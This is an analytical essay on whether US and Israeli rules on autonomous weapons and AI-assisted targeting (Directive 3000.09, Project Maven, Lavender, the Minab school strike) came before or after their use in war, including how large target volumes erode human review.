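Many people who worry about autonomous weapons do not worry about automated air defences. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots wrote that Phalanx and Israel's Iron Dome seemed to leave humans in meaningful control. Both systems operate within tight limits in relatively controlled surroundings, they aim at munitions rather than people, and an operator can override them. There is also no slower alternative, because a sailor who took the time to study an incoming missile would probably be killed by it. None of this applies to a program that recommends houses to bomb the next day, so accepting Phalanx does not commit armies to accepting such a program.

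This seems right as an argument about what is justified, but Bode and Watts are arguing about what armed forces get used to. Part of their evidence is that the special case has already spread within air defence. Phalanx can now fire at small boats, which usually have people in them, and Patriot procedures meant for missiles led to the deaths of three allied airmen.

Officials have also come to describe human control rather loosely. In 2014 a British defence minister, Lord Astor, told Parliament that a human authorises every weapons release, even from Phalanx. Unless British ships never use the automatic mode, "authorise" must include switching the gun on and letting it select targets. A government could describe almost any autonomous weapon this way. However, Bode and Watts do not show that any force adopted a weapon outside air defence because it had grown used to Phalanx, and their study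 was not designed to test this.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students fly a simple flight simulator, some of them with a computer that alerted them to events needing attention. Students with the computer caught 59 per cent of the events it failed to flag, while students without it caught 97 per cent of the same events. When the computer gave wrong advice, about two-thirds of its users followed it, even though their instruments showed that it was wrong.

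In 2024, Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn published a much larger study of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system.

Participants with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little about AI were the most likely to rely on it too much, and this bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also depended on how difficult the task was, how confident participants were in themselves, and whether the adviser was described as highly competent. A short army course may therefore take recruits from distrusting AI to relying on it too much.

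The participants in Horowitz and Kahn's study were members of the public and were not under attack. Professional crews get much more practice, which should reduce the bias, but the Patriot crews' practice had taught them to trust the computer. The results are better evidence that the bias is common than of how large it would be in a real battery.

### What a duty to use judgment can do

Rogers and the Patriot lieutenant both made a decision, so a rule that only requires a human decision would not have prevented either shootdown. Telling them to use their judgment would not have helped much either, because Rogers needed to trust the computer more, the lieutenant needed to trust it less, and neither could easily have known that at the time.

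The more promising changes were specific. Showing altitude on the large screens gives a captain one fact he needs without a frightened sailor having to read it out. Requiring a battery to ask permission before firing brings in someone who can see more of the sky, but the delay is very dangerous when the threat is real. The underlying difficulty is that American naval weapons, according to Fogarty's report, "can reach further and often react more quickly than sensors can evaluate." When that is true, rewording a directive will not give the crew time to evaluate the target.

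When there is more time, a written duty may help, depending on what it holds people accountable for. In a later experiment, Skitka and her colleagues told some participants that they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. These participants checked the computer's advice more carefully and made fewer errors. In another of the group's studies, adding a second crew member made no difference, which suggests that policies that rely on adding a person may not work.

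## Did the United States write its autonomy rules before the weapons?

The weapons came first in air defence, where Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot had been in service for about thirty years when the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, its policy on weapon autonomy, in November 2012. There is a much stronger case that the rules came first for weapons that go out and find their own targets to attack, because American officials have not acknowledged having any in service at the time. No other country had yet formally adopted such a policy, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*.

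The United States had an autonomous weapon long before its 2012 directive on such weapons. In *Army of None*, Paul Scharre describes a version of the Tomahawk missile that the US Navy fielded in the 1980s to search for Soviet ships beyond the horizon and attack them on its own. The Navy never fired it in battle and withdrew it in the early 1990s. Such a weapon can evidently disappear without a rule against it, so the absence of others since 2012 doesn't prove that the directive stopped them.

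### What the directive demands

Both versions require designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that this means someone has to assess the surroundings and decide to use the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. A person therefore does not have to approve each target.

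The Department of Defense's 2023 text is more concrete about testing. Testers must try the weapon in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator before continuing. Engineers must test it again after changes to check that the changes have not weakened its safety features. The display must make clear which actions the operator has to take and which the system will take by itself. Such a display might have helped the Patriot crew that shot down a Navy F-18 in 2003.

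These duties apply to every weapon the directive covers. Some autonomous weapons also need two senior reviews:

- Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve the design. They check, among other things, that it leaves room for human judgment, accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and has a testing plan and a preliminary legal review.
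- Before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the research official and the three must approve the weapon again. By now they need test results, trained operators, written doctrine, a finished legal review, and proof that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves.

"Formal development" starts only after engineers have finished a preliminary design. A company or a military laboratory can therefore build and test an autonomous prototype before any senior official has to review it. The directive's definition of fielding also excludes tests, exercises and experiments.

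The deputy secretary of defense can waive both reviews in cases of "urgent military need". The directive does not define urgency. A waiver does not remove the testing requirements, which are in a separate part of the directive, but it means the reviewing officials do not check the results.

The two versions of the policy differ less than their lengths suggest. Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023) puts the original at 15 pages and the rewrite at 24.

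| | 2012 version | 2023 version |
|---|---|---|
| Military officer who must approve | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Vice chairman |
| Supervised defence without senior review | Bases and vehicles with people in them | Also drones and uncrewed vessels |
| Targets for supervised defence | Anything except people | Equipment only |
| Drones that lose their radio link | Must not start choosing their own targets | No specific rule |
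| Waiver in an emergency | Reviews, but never the legal check | Reviews, with a legal check required elsewhere in the text |
| AI ethics principles | None | Weapons must be consistent with them |

The 2023 text omits the rule on lost radio links, but a drone designed to choose new targets when it loses contact still has an autonomous mode, so it needs both reviews unless another exemption covers it. The Department of Defense's 2012 text was simpler for engineers to follow because it specified exactly what the machine must not do.

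Developers retrain machine-learning models often, and CSIS warned in 2022 that repeating the senior review after each retraining could make an already difficult approval process impossible to pass. The 2023 version requires new reviews only if the algorithms, targets or surroundings "substantially differ" from what officials approved. It sets no threshold for "substantially", so a weapon could change considerably over many small updates without any one of them clearly needing a review.

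### The exemptions and what was already in service

Most of the autonomy that American forces already used in 2012 fell into a class that did not need senior review.

- Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt. This covers homing missiles, which pilots had been firing at chosen aircraft for decades.
- Operator-supervised weapons are exempt when they defend a base, ship or vehicle against a sudden or massed attack. This covers the automatic modes of Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot.
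- Autonomous weapons that use non-lethal means such as jamming against equipment are exempt.

The directive does not cover mines or cyber weapons. Kathleen Hicks, the deputy secretary who signed the 2023 version, named Aegis and Phalanx as examples of autonomy that the department had used for decades, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*.

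For these weapons, the directive plainly codified existing use. That was understandable, since dozens of armed forces relied on automatic missile defence and a ban on Phalanx would not have survived the navy's objections. As a result, however, the strictest requirements fell on weapons that no American unit would have to give up.

The exemptions also give designers a reason to keep a person involved. Suppose the Army wants a drone that patrols a valley and attacks any armoured vehicle it recognises. "Any armoured vehicle" is a type of target rather than a specific group, so the drone is autonomous, and it needs both reviews because it is for attack. If the Army instead has an operator tap each vehicle on a screen, and does not intend to use any mode that skips this step, almost the same drone is semi-autonomous and needs neither review.

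A commander who later wanted the drone to attack by itself would need approval first, even if the change only meant switching one software setting. Heavy jamming during a war would give that commander a strong reason to ask for the waiver.

### Reviews that may never have happened

In March 2019, more than six years after the first directive, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. CSIS wrote in 2022 that no organisation in the department had tried to complete the review, and called this perhaps the strongest proof of how demanding the process was.

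The review may also have gone unused because nobody needed it. The defensive systems were exempt, humans chose the targets for remotely piloted drones, and American forces spent those years fighting enemies who could seldom jam American radio links. The lack of use alone doesn't show whether the review frightened people off or there was nothing to review.

The process may have begun since then. In August 2023, a senior Pentagon AI expert told DefenseScoop that the department had started it and that the details were classified. Officials have declined to discuss particular weapons.

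The Congressional Research Service wrote in May 2023 that the United States did not have lethal autonomous weapons. By January 2025 it had softened this to "is not known to" have them, and its March 2026 edition reports only that senior officials have not confirmed whether the country has developed or is developing them. The analysts may just have become more careful with their wording, but the 2022 answer cannot be assumed to still hold. In July 2026, Just Security reported only that nobody had publicly described an American deployment of a fully autonomous attack weapon.

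Some evidence suggests that projects do not always follow the newer parts of the directive. The 2023 version ties AI in weapons to the Pentagon's ethics principles and its strategy for responsible AI. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October 2026 report by a congressional watchdog. In that report, officials said that AI weapons and other projects do not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines. The projects surveyed included weapons with target recognition. These findings do not show that anyone skipped a senior review, which is a much more formal step.

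### The rule that officials remember

Many people in the Pentagon seem to think the directive is stricter than it is. CSIS gives two examples from 2021. Colonel Marc Pelini, who handled requirements for the military's counter-drone office, said "we don't have the authority to have a human out of the loop". General Mike Murray, the head of Army Futures Command, thought existing policy was consistent with his view that a human must take part in any decision to use lethal force against a person.

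The directive contains no such requirement. Pelini's mistake is more striking because his office worked on weapons that shoot down drones, and CSIS notes that the directive expressly exempted such uses of autonomy from senior review. If he acted on what he said, his office would have ruled out weapons the policy allowed.

The belief has persisted despite a rewrite of the directive and several public corrections. In June 2026 a defence official told NOTUS, for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under Directive 3000.09 "a human operator has always been in the loop". The official may have meant only that somebody switches the weapon on, much as a British minister once described Phalanx, or may have been trying to reassure a reporter. Neither would explain Pelini's complaint about what he could not do.

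Officers' beliefs about the directive therefore seem likely to have restrained them more than its text did. A staff officer who thinks a weapon is forbidden will not propose it, so no review board will consider it. But CSIS records what these officers believed and gives no example of anyone dropping a weapon because of that belief. Murray also described the human role as where he himself drew the line, so he might have held to it under any policy.

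A restraint that rests on a mistaken belief in a ban disappears once people read the directive. Michael Horowitz, who ran the 2023 revision, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" and that one aim was to clarify what the directive meant (Breaking Defense, 2023). Outside experts read the result as approval for robotic weapons. Both descriptions may be right, since the legal position had hardly changed but anyone who had believed in a ban could now see that there was none.

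### The rewrite that has not appeared

The Pentagon replaced the directive in 2023, after ten years. Less than three and a half years later, on 5 June 2026, the White House memorandum NSPM-11 ordered another change to it, with a 90-day deadline that expired on 3 September. The memorandum also changed suppliers' terms.

The Pentagon had apparently not published an update by early December, so the 2023 version is still the latest public one, and outsiders cannot tell what the new one will change. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of any change, so some members may learn of it before the public does.

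There are some hints that policy is moving toward faster fielding. Pete Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (quoted in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the administration has proposed cutting the budget of the Pentagon's operational testing office by two-thirds. That office oversees much of the testing the directive requires, so a cut of that size could weaken the directive even if its text stays the same. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth also issued guidance in November to speed up approvals for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons.

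On the other hand, NSPM-11 calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command, and Horowitz told NOTUS he was not very worried about the rewrite because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat and former Marine, was more worried. In a letter of 12 June, which DefenseScoop obtained (*Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*), he warned that hasty changes could lead to friendly fire, and that American forces could lose access to bases on an ally's territory if an accident happened there.

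The yearly review may matter more than the missed deadline. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, complained to NOTUS that an AI policy can be out of date within six months. A yearly review would help with that, and would also give officials a regular chance to adjust the directive to whatever the services had just bought.

### Congress and the 2027 defence bill

Until 2026, Congress required updates on the directive but did not write the rules itself. Its annual defence acts first required briefings on changes to the directive, then yearly reports until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and most recently a notice within 30 days of any waiver. The notice must be unclassified, though it can have a classified annex, and must give the reason for the waiver, the weapon and the expected duration.

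The 2027 bill could go much further. On 10 June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft that would turn the two senior reviews into law. It would also require, according to Liang:

- means for a person to supervise the weapon, stop it and take manual control
- records of the data and logic behind each choice of target
- a register of failures and near misses
- a ban on letting AI decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon

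The same draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so it is hardly opposed to them. It also does not settle what counts as human judgment. The list describes what a machine must allow a person to do, but an operator could have all of those controls and still approve targets without thinking. Basumallik and colleagues add that the draft does not address the waiver, so it is unclear whether the deputy secretary could still set the reviews aside.

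The shorter House version would give the Pentagon a year to update its own policy, including procedures for naming the commanders or operators responsible for authorising, supervising and ending an attack. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the text passed by the full House with a Senate text that had only cleared committee. In November the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited the Senate version as a bill, and no final text appears to have become law by early December.

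If the Senate's draft became law, a defence secretary could no longer cancel the reviews on their own authority. Officials have not admitted any American use of an autonomous attack weapon, so the law would still come before the first acknowledged use.

### A command for drones already bought

In August 2023 Hicks announced Replicator, a programme to field thousands of cheap drones within two years. She said the drones were "not synonymous" with autonomous weapons. Within months, Bajak (2023) reported in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* that the purchases might still force a decision on autonomous weapons.

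The organisation to run such drones is coming later. Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reports that in July 2026 Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for buying unmanned systems. Peniston (2026), in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, reports that on 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, one of the top-level headquarters that direct operations, such as the one for the Pacific.

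*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo that set the command's timetable. The Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The command needs legislation, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate whatever authority he already has if Congress does not act.

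It is not yet clear whether the command would write doctrine. The approved mission statement includes integrating the forces with industry to build cheap unmanned systems quickly, and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying things that cost more than the drones. It does not mention doctrine or limits on force. The Senate committee's draft, written almost four months before Hegseth's announcement, would create a robotics command whose duties include doctrine. If Congress combines the two plans, the new headquarters would issue its first joint doctrine more than four years after Replicator began.

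The directive allows some weapons to be fielded before their doctrine is ready. For a weapon that needs senior review, officials must confirm before fielding that doctrine and training are available. The directive also requires doctrine for exempt weapons, but officials do not have to confirm that it is available before fielding them. Most of the drones probably count as semi-autonomous weapons, which are exempt, so they could reach units before their doctrine does. The services can write their own guidance in the meantime, and presumably some have. Even so, the Senate Appropriations Committee complained in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that lessons from modern battlefields were reaching American training and doctrine slowly and incompletely.

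By October 2027 many crews will have been using these drones for years. The command's doctrine writers will be able to learn from how crews use them, but will find it awkward to forbid what crews are already doing.

### Did the directive shape anything?

The directive may have worked early, by making autonomous attack weapons so troublesome to propose that designers kept a human in the decision. Two drones fit this explanation. The maker of the Altius drone has said that an operator must approve each target, although the drone could apparently attack without that approval. Earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an attack drone, could pursue a chosen target after losing their radio link, but Just Security reports that operators flew them most of the way and gave up control only for the final dive.

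On the other reading, the directive was so loose that it never blocked anything. It exempted weapons the services already had, left its central standard undefined and included a waiver. The weapons were missing because the technology was unreliable and remote control worked well enough. This reading also fits the Altius and the Switchblade, since a sensible operator would want to check an unreliable machine's targets whatever the policy was.

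Telling the readings apart would require a case in which a service wanted an autonomous weapon, had one that worked, and changed or dropped it because of the directive. No such case is public, but this is only weak evidence against the first reading, because refusals and abandoned proposals seldom become public.

The second reading describes the text better, but the first is partly true of the people who worked under it. The paperwork gave them a reason to choose designs with a human in the loop, and officers who misremembered the policy had a further reason to avoid anything else. Neither effect hampered the services much between 2012 and 2022, because for most of that decade American forces could manage without autonomous weapons. The early bans on other weapons also held mostly where armed forces could manage without the banned weapon.

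The four-outcome test cannot yet classify autonomous attack weapons, because there is a date for the rule but none for the first use. Fighting an enemy who can jam every radio link would test the rule severely, and the result would most likely appear in a waiver from the deputy secretary. Any waiver now requires an unclassified notice to Congress, so the first one could be better evidence about the directive than anything from its first fourteen years.

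## Which came first in AI-assisted targeting?

American forces began using AI to search drone video for possible targets in late 2017. In April 2026, more than eight years later, the Pentagon approved the first joint targeting doctrine known to give AI a substantial role, and it has not published the text.

The law of war and ordinary targeting procedures covered AI targeting software from the start, but rules written specifically for it came late. Directive 3000.09 did not fill that gap, since it may not cover software that only recommends targets. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) describes a regulatory gap for AI in target development. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, also thinks the Pentagon already applies something close to meaningful human control, though in a disjointed form.

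### From drone video to every command

Robert Work, then deputy defence secretary, set up Project Maven in April 2017. Drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, and Work wanted software that could pick out vehicles, people and buildings in the footage. Google did some of the early work but let its contract lapse after employees protested. The data company Palantir later built the Maven Smart System, a digital map that combines many kinds of intelligence and manages the steps towards a strike.

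| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 2017 | Project Maven begins |
| Late 2017 | First algorithms reach units fighting the Islamic State |
| September 2018 | Pentagon issues the joint targeting doctrine that is still the latest public edition |
| February 2024 | Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, confirms that Maven helped find targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria |
| 28 February 2026 | War with Iran begins, and Central Command uses Maven from the first day |
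| March 2026 | Pentagon memo announces that Maven will become a permanent programme |
| April 2026 | Pentagon approves the revised targeting doctrine |
| 25 June 2026 | Bloomberg reveals the revision |

Every regional command was already using Maven when the Pentagon decided to make it permanent, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote in the March memo that the new status would provide stable funding. The Pentagon approved the doctrine about a month after that decision.

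Much of the working practice came from the XVIII Airborne Corps, an Army headquarters in North Carolina. In a 2024 study for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, Emelia Probasco reported that about 20 people there could match the output of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* now recommends that the Pentagon's AI office collect and spread the corps's practices, and that commands use such tools in real operations. This is open advice to let use come before doctrine. It is sensible in that exercises imitate war poorly, but it also means that some early mistakes will happen during a war.

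NATO adopted a principle of "appropriate levels of judgment and care" for military AI in October 2021, as The Cove notes, before it bought its own version of Maven in March 2025. But the principle covers every military use of AI, including software that orders spare parts, so it is too general to show that rules for targeting came first.

### What the software does at each step

The path from a picture to a strike goes roughly as follows.

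1. Finding: image-recognition software marks possible launchers, vehicles and buildings in satellite and drone pictures. Maven puts the marks on a map together with other intelligence.
2. Nominating: an analyst selects a mark that seems worth attacking and moves it into a list of proposed targets. ABC17 News, a Missouri station that carried a CNN report on Maven, describes how this single workflow replaced eight or nine separate systems.
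3. Ranking: the software puts the proposed targets in order of priority.
4. Matching: it suggests an aircraft or missile for each target, taking account of things like distance and available munitions.
5. Approving: a commander decides whether to strike, usually with advice from intelligence and legal officers.
6. Assessing: after the strike, analysts compare new pictures with old ones to judge the damage, and the software can help with that too.

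People nominate and approve the targets, but the software strongly influences which ones they consider. No analyst will nominate a launcher that the software fails to mark, and a commander with time to review fifty targets will probably look at the fifty that the software ranked highest.

In the Iran war, Maven also included Claude, a language model from Anthropic. Anthropic is in a legal dispute with the Pentagon over limits on Claude's use. Language models add a different kind of error. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) explains that they predict likely sequences of words, so they are usually but not always right. Readers may be less likely to doubt a fluent summary of a mistaken report than a blurry picture.

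Published figures for the war are large but imprecise. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that Central Command used Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* mentions claims that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the same period. People have probably used one number for both targets generated and targets struck, because if both figures were exact, commanders would have rejected almost none of the generated targets.

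The evidence for the first four days is firmer. *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, in Task & Purpose, quotes a sworn declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, that the military used AI to send over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours. This does not mean that AI discovered the targets. American intelligence had kept files on Iranian bases for years, and for many of them Maven may only have retrieved the file, ranked the target and suggested a weapon. That is consistent with Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026), which cites senior officials as saying that Maven identified the top-priority targets and helped choose the weapons.

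### The doctrine of April 2026

*USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg story of 25 June that was based on internal Pentagon documents. Under current procedures, a person starts each action. The revised doctrine describes a move towards systems in which AI could start some steps while a person supervises.

Wondrasek (2026), in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*, an article on a software company's blog, quotes more of the doctrine, which refers to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and is meant to "increase the tempo of operations". It contains a warning about relying too much on AI output and an acknowledgement of serious moral and legal dilemmas, but no ethical guidelines for them.

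Wondrasek concludes that the new wording ends the assumption that a human always pulls the trigger. That goes further than the reported text, because "actions" could mean several things. Suppose the software detects what may be a missile launcher in a new satellite picture. It could send a drone for a closer look, which would worry few people. It could add the launcher to the list of proposed targets, or it could assign an aircraft to attack unless an officer objects. A person would be monitoring in all three cases, but only in the last would the strike go ahead if that person did nothing.

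DiNapoli objects to labeling people "in the loop" or "on the loop" because the label depends on where somebody draws the loop, and it sets no minimum for how much the person must know or do. In his example, a driver using adaptive cruise control steers and decides when to switch it on, so the driver is in the loop of driving the car, but only on the loop of keeping a safe distance, where the driver just watches. Likewise, a commander who approves every strike can be in the loop for strikes while only monitoring how the software builds the list.

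A spokesperson for the Joint Staff, which serves the country's most senior officers, told Bloomberg that the revision came from years of comprehensive study and drew on lessons from different operations. Another defence official said the Pentagon's current AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously.

The Joint Staff's reply is good evidence that the Iran war did not produce the whole revision, since the war was less than nine weeks old at the end of April and joint doctrine usually takes much longer to write. But the reply does not show that the doctrine came before the practice. Maven had been in use for most of any plausible study period, and the lessons presumably included some from Maven. The second official's statement is also compatible with the doctrine, because it is about present tools, while the doctrine describes future ones. The statement is also narrow, since a tool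 that selected targets but left the striking to people would not contradict it.

The Russian state outlet Sputnik also reports, in its Chinese-language summary of the Bloomberg story, *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), that the speed of future wars and rivals' progress in AI might require American forces to start using fully autonomous systems. Sputnik has an obvious interest in making the Pentagon look reckless, so this claim should carry little weight until the text is public.

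Software that recommends targets when people ask it to was probably used first and codified later. The order may be different for actions that AI starts. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026), published three days after Bloomberg's story, describes a tool made of software agents, which are programs that carry out several steps on their own. If such tools are only now reaching commands, the doctrine came before their wide use. It would be an unusual early rule, though, because it reportedly permits a practice before anyone has much experience of it.

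### Lavender and the Gospel

Israel's army used AI targeting software on a large scale before the United States did. Its Gospel software recommends buildings and other structures to attack. According to press reports, Lavender rates people by how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Aviv Kochavi, a former army chief, said in 2023 that the army had once found about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that an AI system had produced 100 a day during the May 2021 war. The army attacked about half of those targets.

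Most of what outsiders know about Lavender comes from an April 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, which The Foreign Service Journal (2026) cites as proof that the danger of AI in targeting is not hypothetical. Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, none of whom he named. They described the following practice in the first weeks of the Gaza war:

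- Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants.
- About two weeks into the war, staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found the software right about 90 per cent of the time. The army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the underlying intelligence.
- Officers often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to make sure that the target was male.
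- For a junior militant, the army accepted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians. For a senior commander it sometimes accepted more than 100.

The army denied much of this. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify terrorists or predict who is one, and that Lavender is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and that officers assess the expected civilian harm separately for every strike. Part of the disagreement is about wording, since a database that gives each person a score could fit both descriptions. Only the army's own records could settle the factual dispute over the 20 seconds.

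Later reporting supported the claim about civilian casualties. In December 2024 a *New York Times* investigation found that an order issued on 7 October 2023, hours after the Hamas attack began, let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian lives in a strike. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed that day but said its forces still followed the law.

In Gaza, a written rule apparently set how many civilians a strike could kill, and practice set how carefully anyone checked the target. The dates help separate these two causes, which critics of AI tend to merge. Senior leaders ordered the higher casualty limit about two weeks before officers got permission to adopt Lavender's lists, so routine use of the software in that war cannot have caused it. Nobody has produced an order setting the 20-second review, which seems to have developed as officers worked through a very long list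 for a commander who wanted targets. The harm depended on both the order and the practice, though the order would have been deadly with any list.

### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the Iran war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian harm, counts at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. Iranian state media later reported 182 dead. The school stood beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base.

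The US government has been slow to accept responsibility. The military said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible. That finding matched the satellite pictures and videos the paper had collected.

The mistake fairly clearly began with an outdated target record. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, which relays a CNN investigation, satellite pictures from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound. By 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance, but the American target record still described the old site. Officials had been warned about old target data, and analysts could not update all of it before the war. One person familiar with the strike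 said the building was on the approved list as a factory, according to a *Washington Post* report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

Whether AI played a part is less clear. In March, officials told *The New York Times* that the cause was probably human error, and Central Command declined to comment on any role for AI. In September, Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported that a Pentagon investigation had found that AI-assisted targeting and outdated intelligence both contributed. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), Bloomberg had reported that Maven recommended the site. But the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry in late October. David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of Central Command, said he believed AI had helped with the targeting and a human had made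 the final decision.

These accounts could all be true. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) describes the basic problem as an outdated record that passed through the whole targeting process. Maven could have ranked the site correctly from the wrong information in that record, and an officer could have approved it based on the same information.

Outdated records have caused disasters without AI. In 1999 an American bomber destroyed part of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because planners had identified the wrong building and the databases meant to catch such errors did not have the embassy's new address. In a CNN report carried by KEYT, a Californian station, an official said the failures behind the Minab strike also went back years.

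Maven contributed to the mistake if, without it, someone would have looked at a recent picture of the school. It may have done so without malfunctioning, by letting planners put together a longer list of targets than analysts could keep up to date. The missiles hit the school within hours of the war's start, so the target was almost certainly on a list from before the war, and the rush of the campaign itself can hardly explain the mistake. The planners' deadline might explain it, but there is no public record of how long anyone spent on this target.

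Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026). If the new procedures last, this would be a case in which use came first and restraint followed. Software should be good at noticing a new fence in a satellite picture. It would help less if the checking program relied on the same outdated file as the program that proposed the target. Automation bias could also make officers less careful once two programs agreed.

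### How volume changes a norm

Suppose a headquarters has a rule that a trained reviewer must examine every recommended target before a commander approves it. Its ten reviewers each work twelve hours a day, which gives them 10 × 12 × 3,600 = 432,000 seconds a day in total. Suppose also that finding a recent satellite picture and comparing it with the file takes five minutes.

| Recommendations a day | Average time for each | Share that could get the picture check |
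|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 432 seconds | All |
| 10,000 | 43 seconds | 14 per cent |
| 21,600 | 20 seconds | 7 per cent |

At 1,000 recommendations, reviewers can check the picture for each one and still have two minutes to think. At 10,000, they could check the picture for only one in seven, and they would have to ignore the rest. The last row shows how many recommendations the same ten people would get through at the speed Abraham's sources described.

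Missed errors increase faster than the number of targets when reviewers spend less time on each one. Suppose 2 per cent of recommendations are wrong, and a seven-minute review catches 80 per cent of the errors while a 43-second review catches 30 per cent. With 1,000 recommendations and seven-minute reviews, reviewers miss 4 of the 20 errors. With 10,000 recommendations and 43-second reviews, they miss 140 of 200. Ten times as many recommendations lead to 35 times as many missed errors, even though the software's error rate is unchanged.

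The headquarters has also complied with its rule throughout, since a trained reviewer examined every target. But reviewers used to compare the file with a recent picture, and now they glance at a summary. New reviewers will learn the faster way from their colleagues. If a commander then reprimands someone for causing a backlog by spending seven minutes on a target, the faster way has become a usage norm, even though the wording of the rule is unchanged.

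Some targets need less review than others. A missile launcher alone in a desert may need ten seconds, which leaves more time for a building in a town, and other analysts may have studied a target carefully before it reached the reviewers. A sensible headquarters would sort the easy cases from the hard ones. With 10,000 recommendations, however, the software would probably have to do the sorting, and the Minab site would have looked easy to anyone who trusted the file. The headquarters could also hire ninety more reviewers to restore the original 432 seconds, but it would lose much of the saving in staff that makes the software attractive.

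An AI system that finds many more targets can weaken restraint even if every recommendation is correct. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank in Washington, points out that the law of war permits attacks on military targets but does not require them. Forces have often left lawful targets alone, sometimes for moral reasons and sometimes because they could not attack them all. In Carnegie's illustration, a human team finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system finds 50 in a day. At that rate, the system would find more than 18,000 a year, and a force with enough munitions would no longer have to decide which of them are worth striking.

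Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that the standard of civilian protection "drifts downward" as states accept less human judgment. This drift is avoidable, because a commander with 50 options could choose the five with the fewest civilians nearby. Whether commanders do so depends on their orders, and the Israeli order of October 2023 made that choice less likely.

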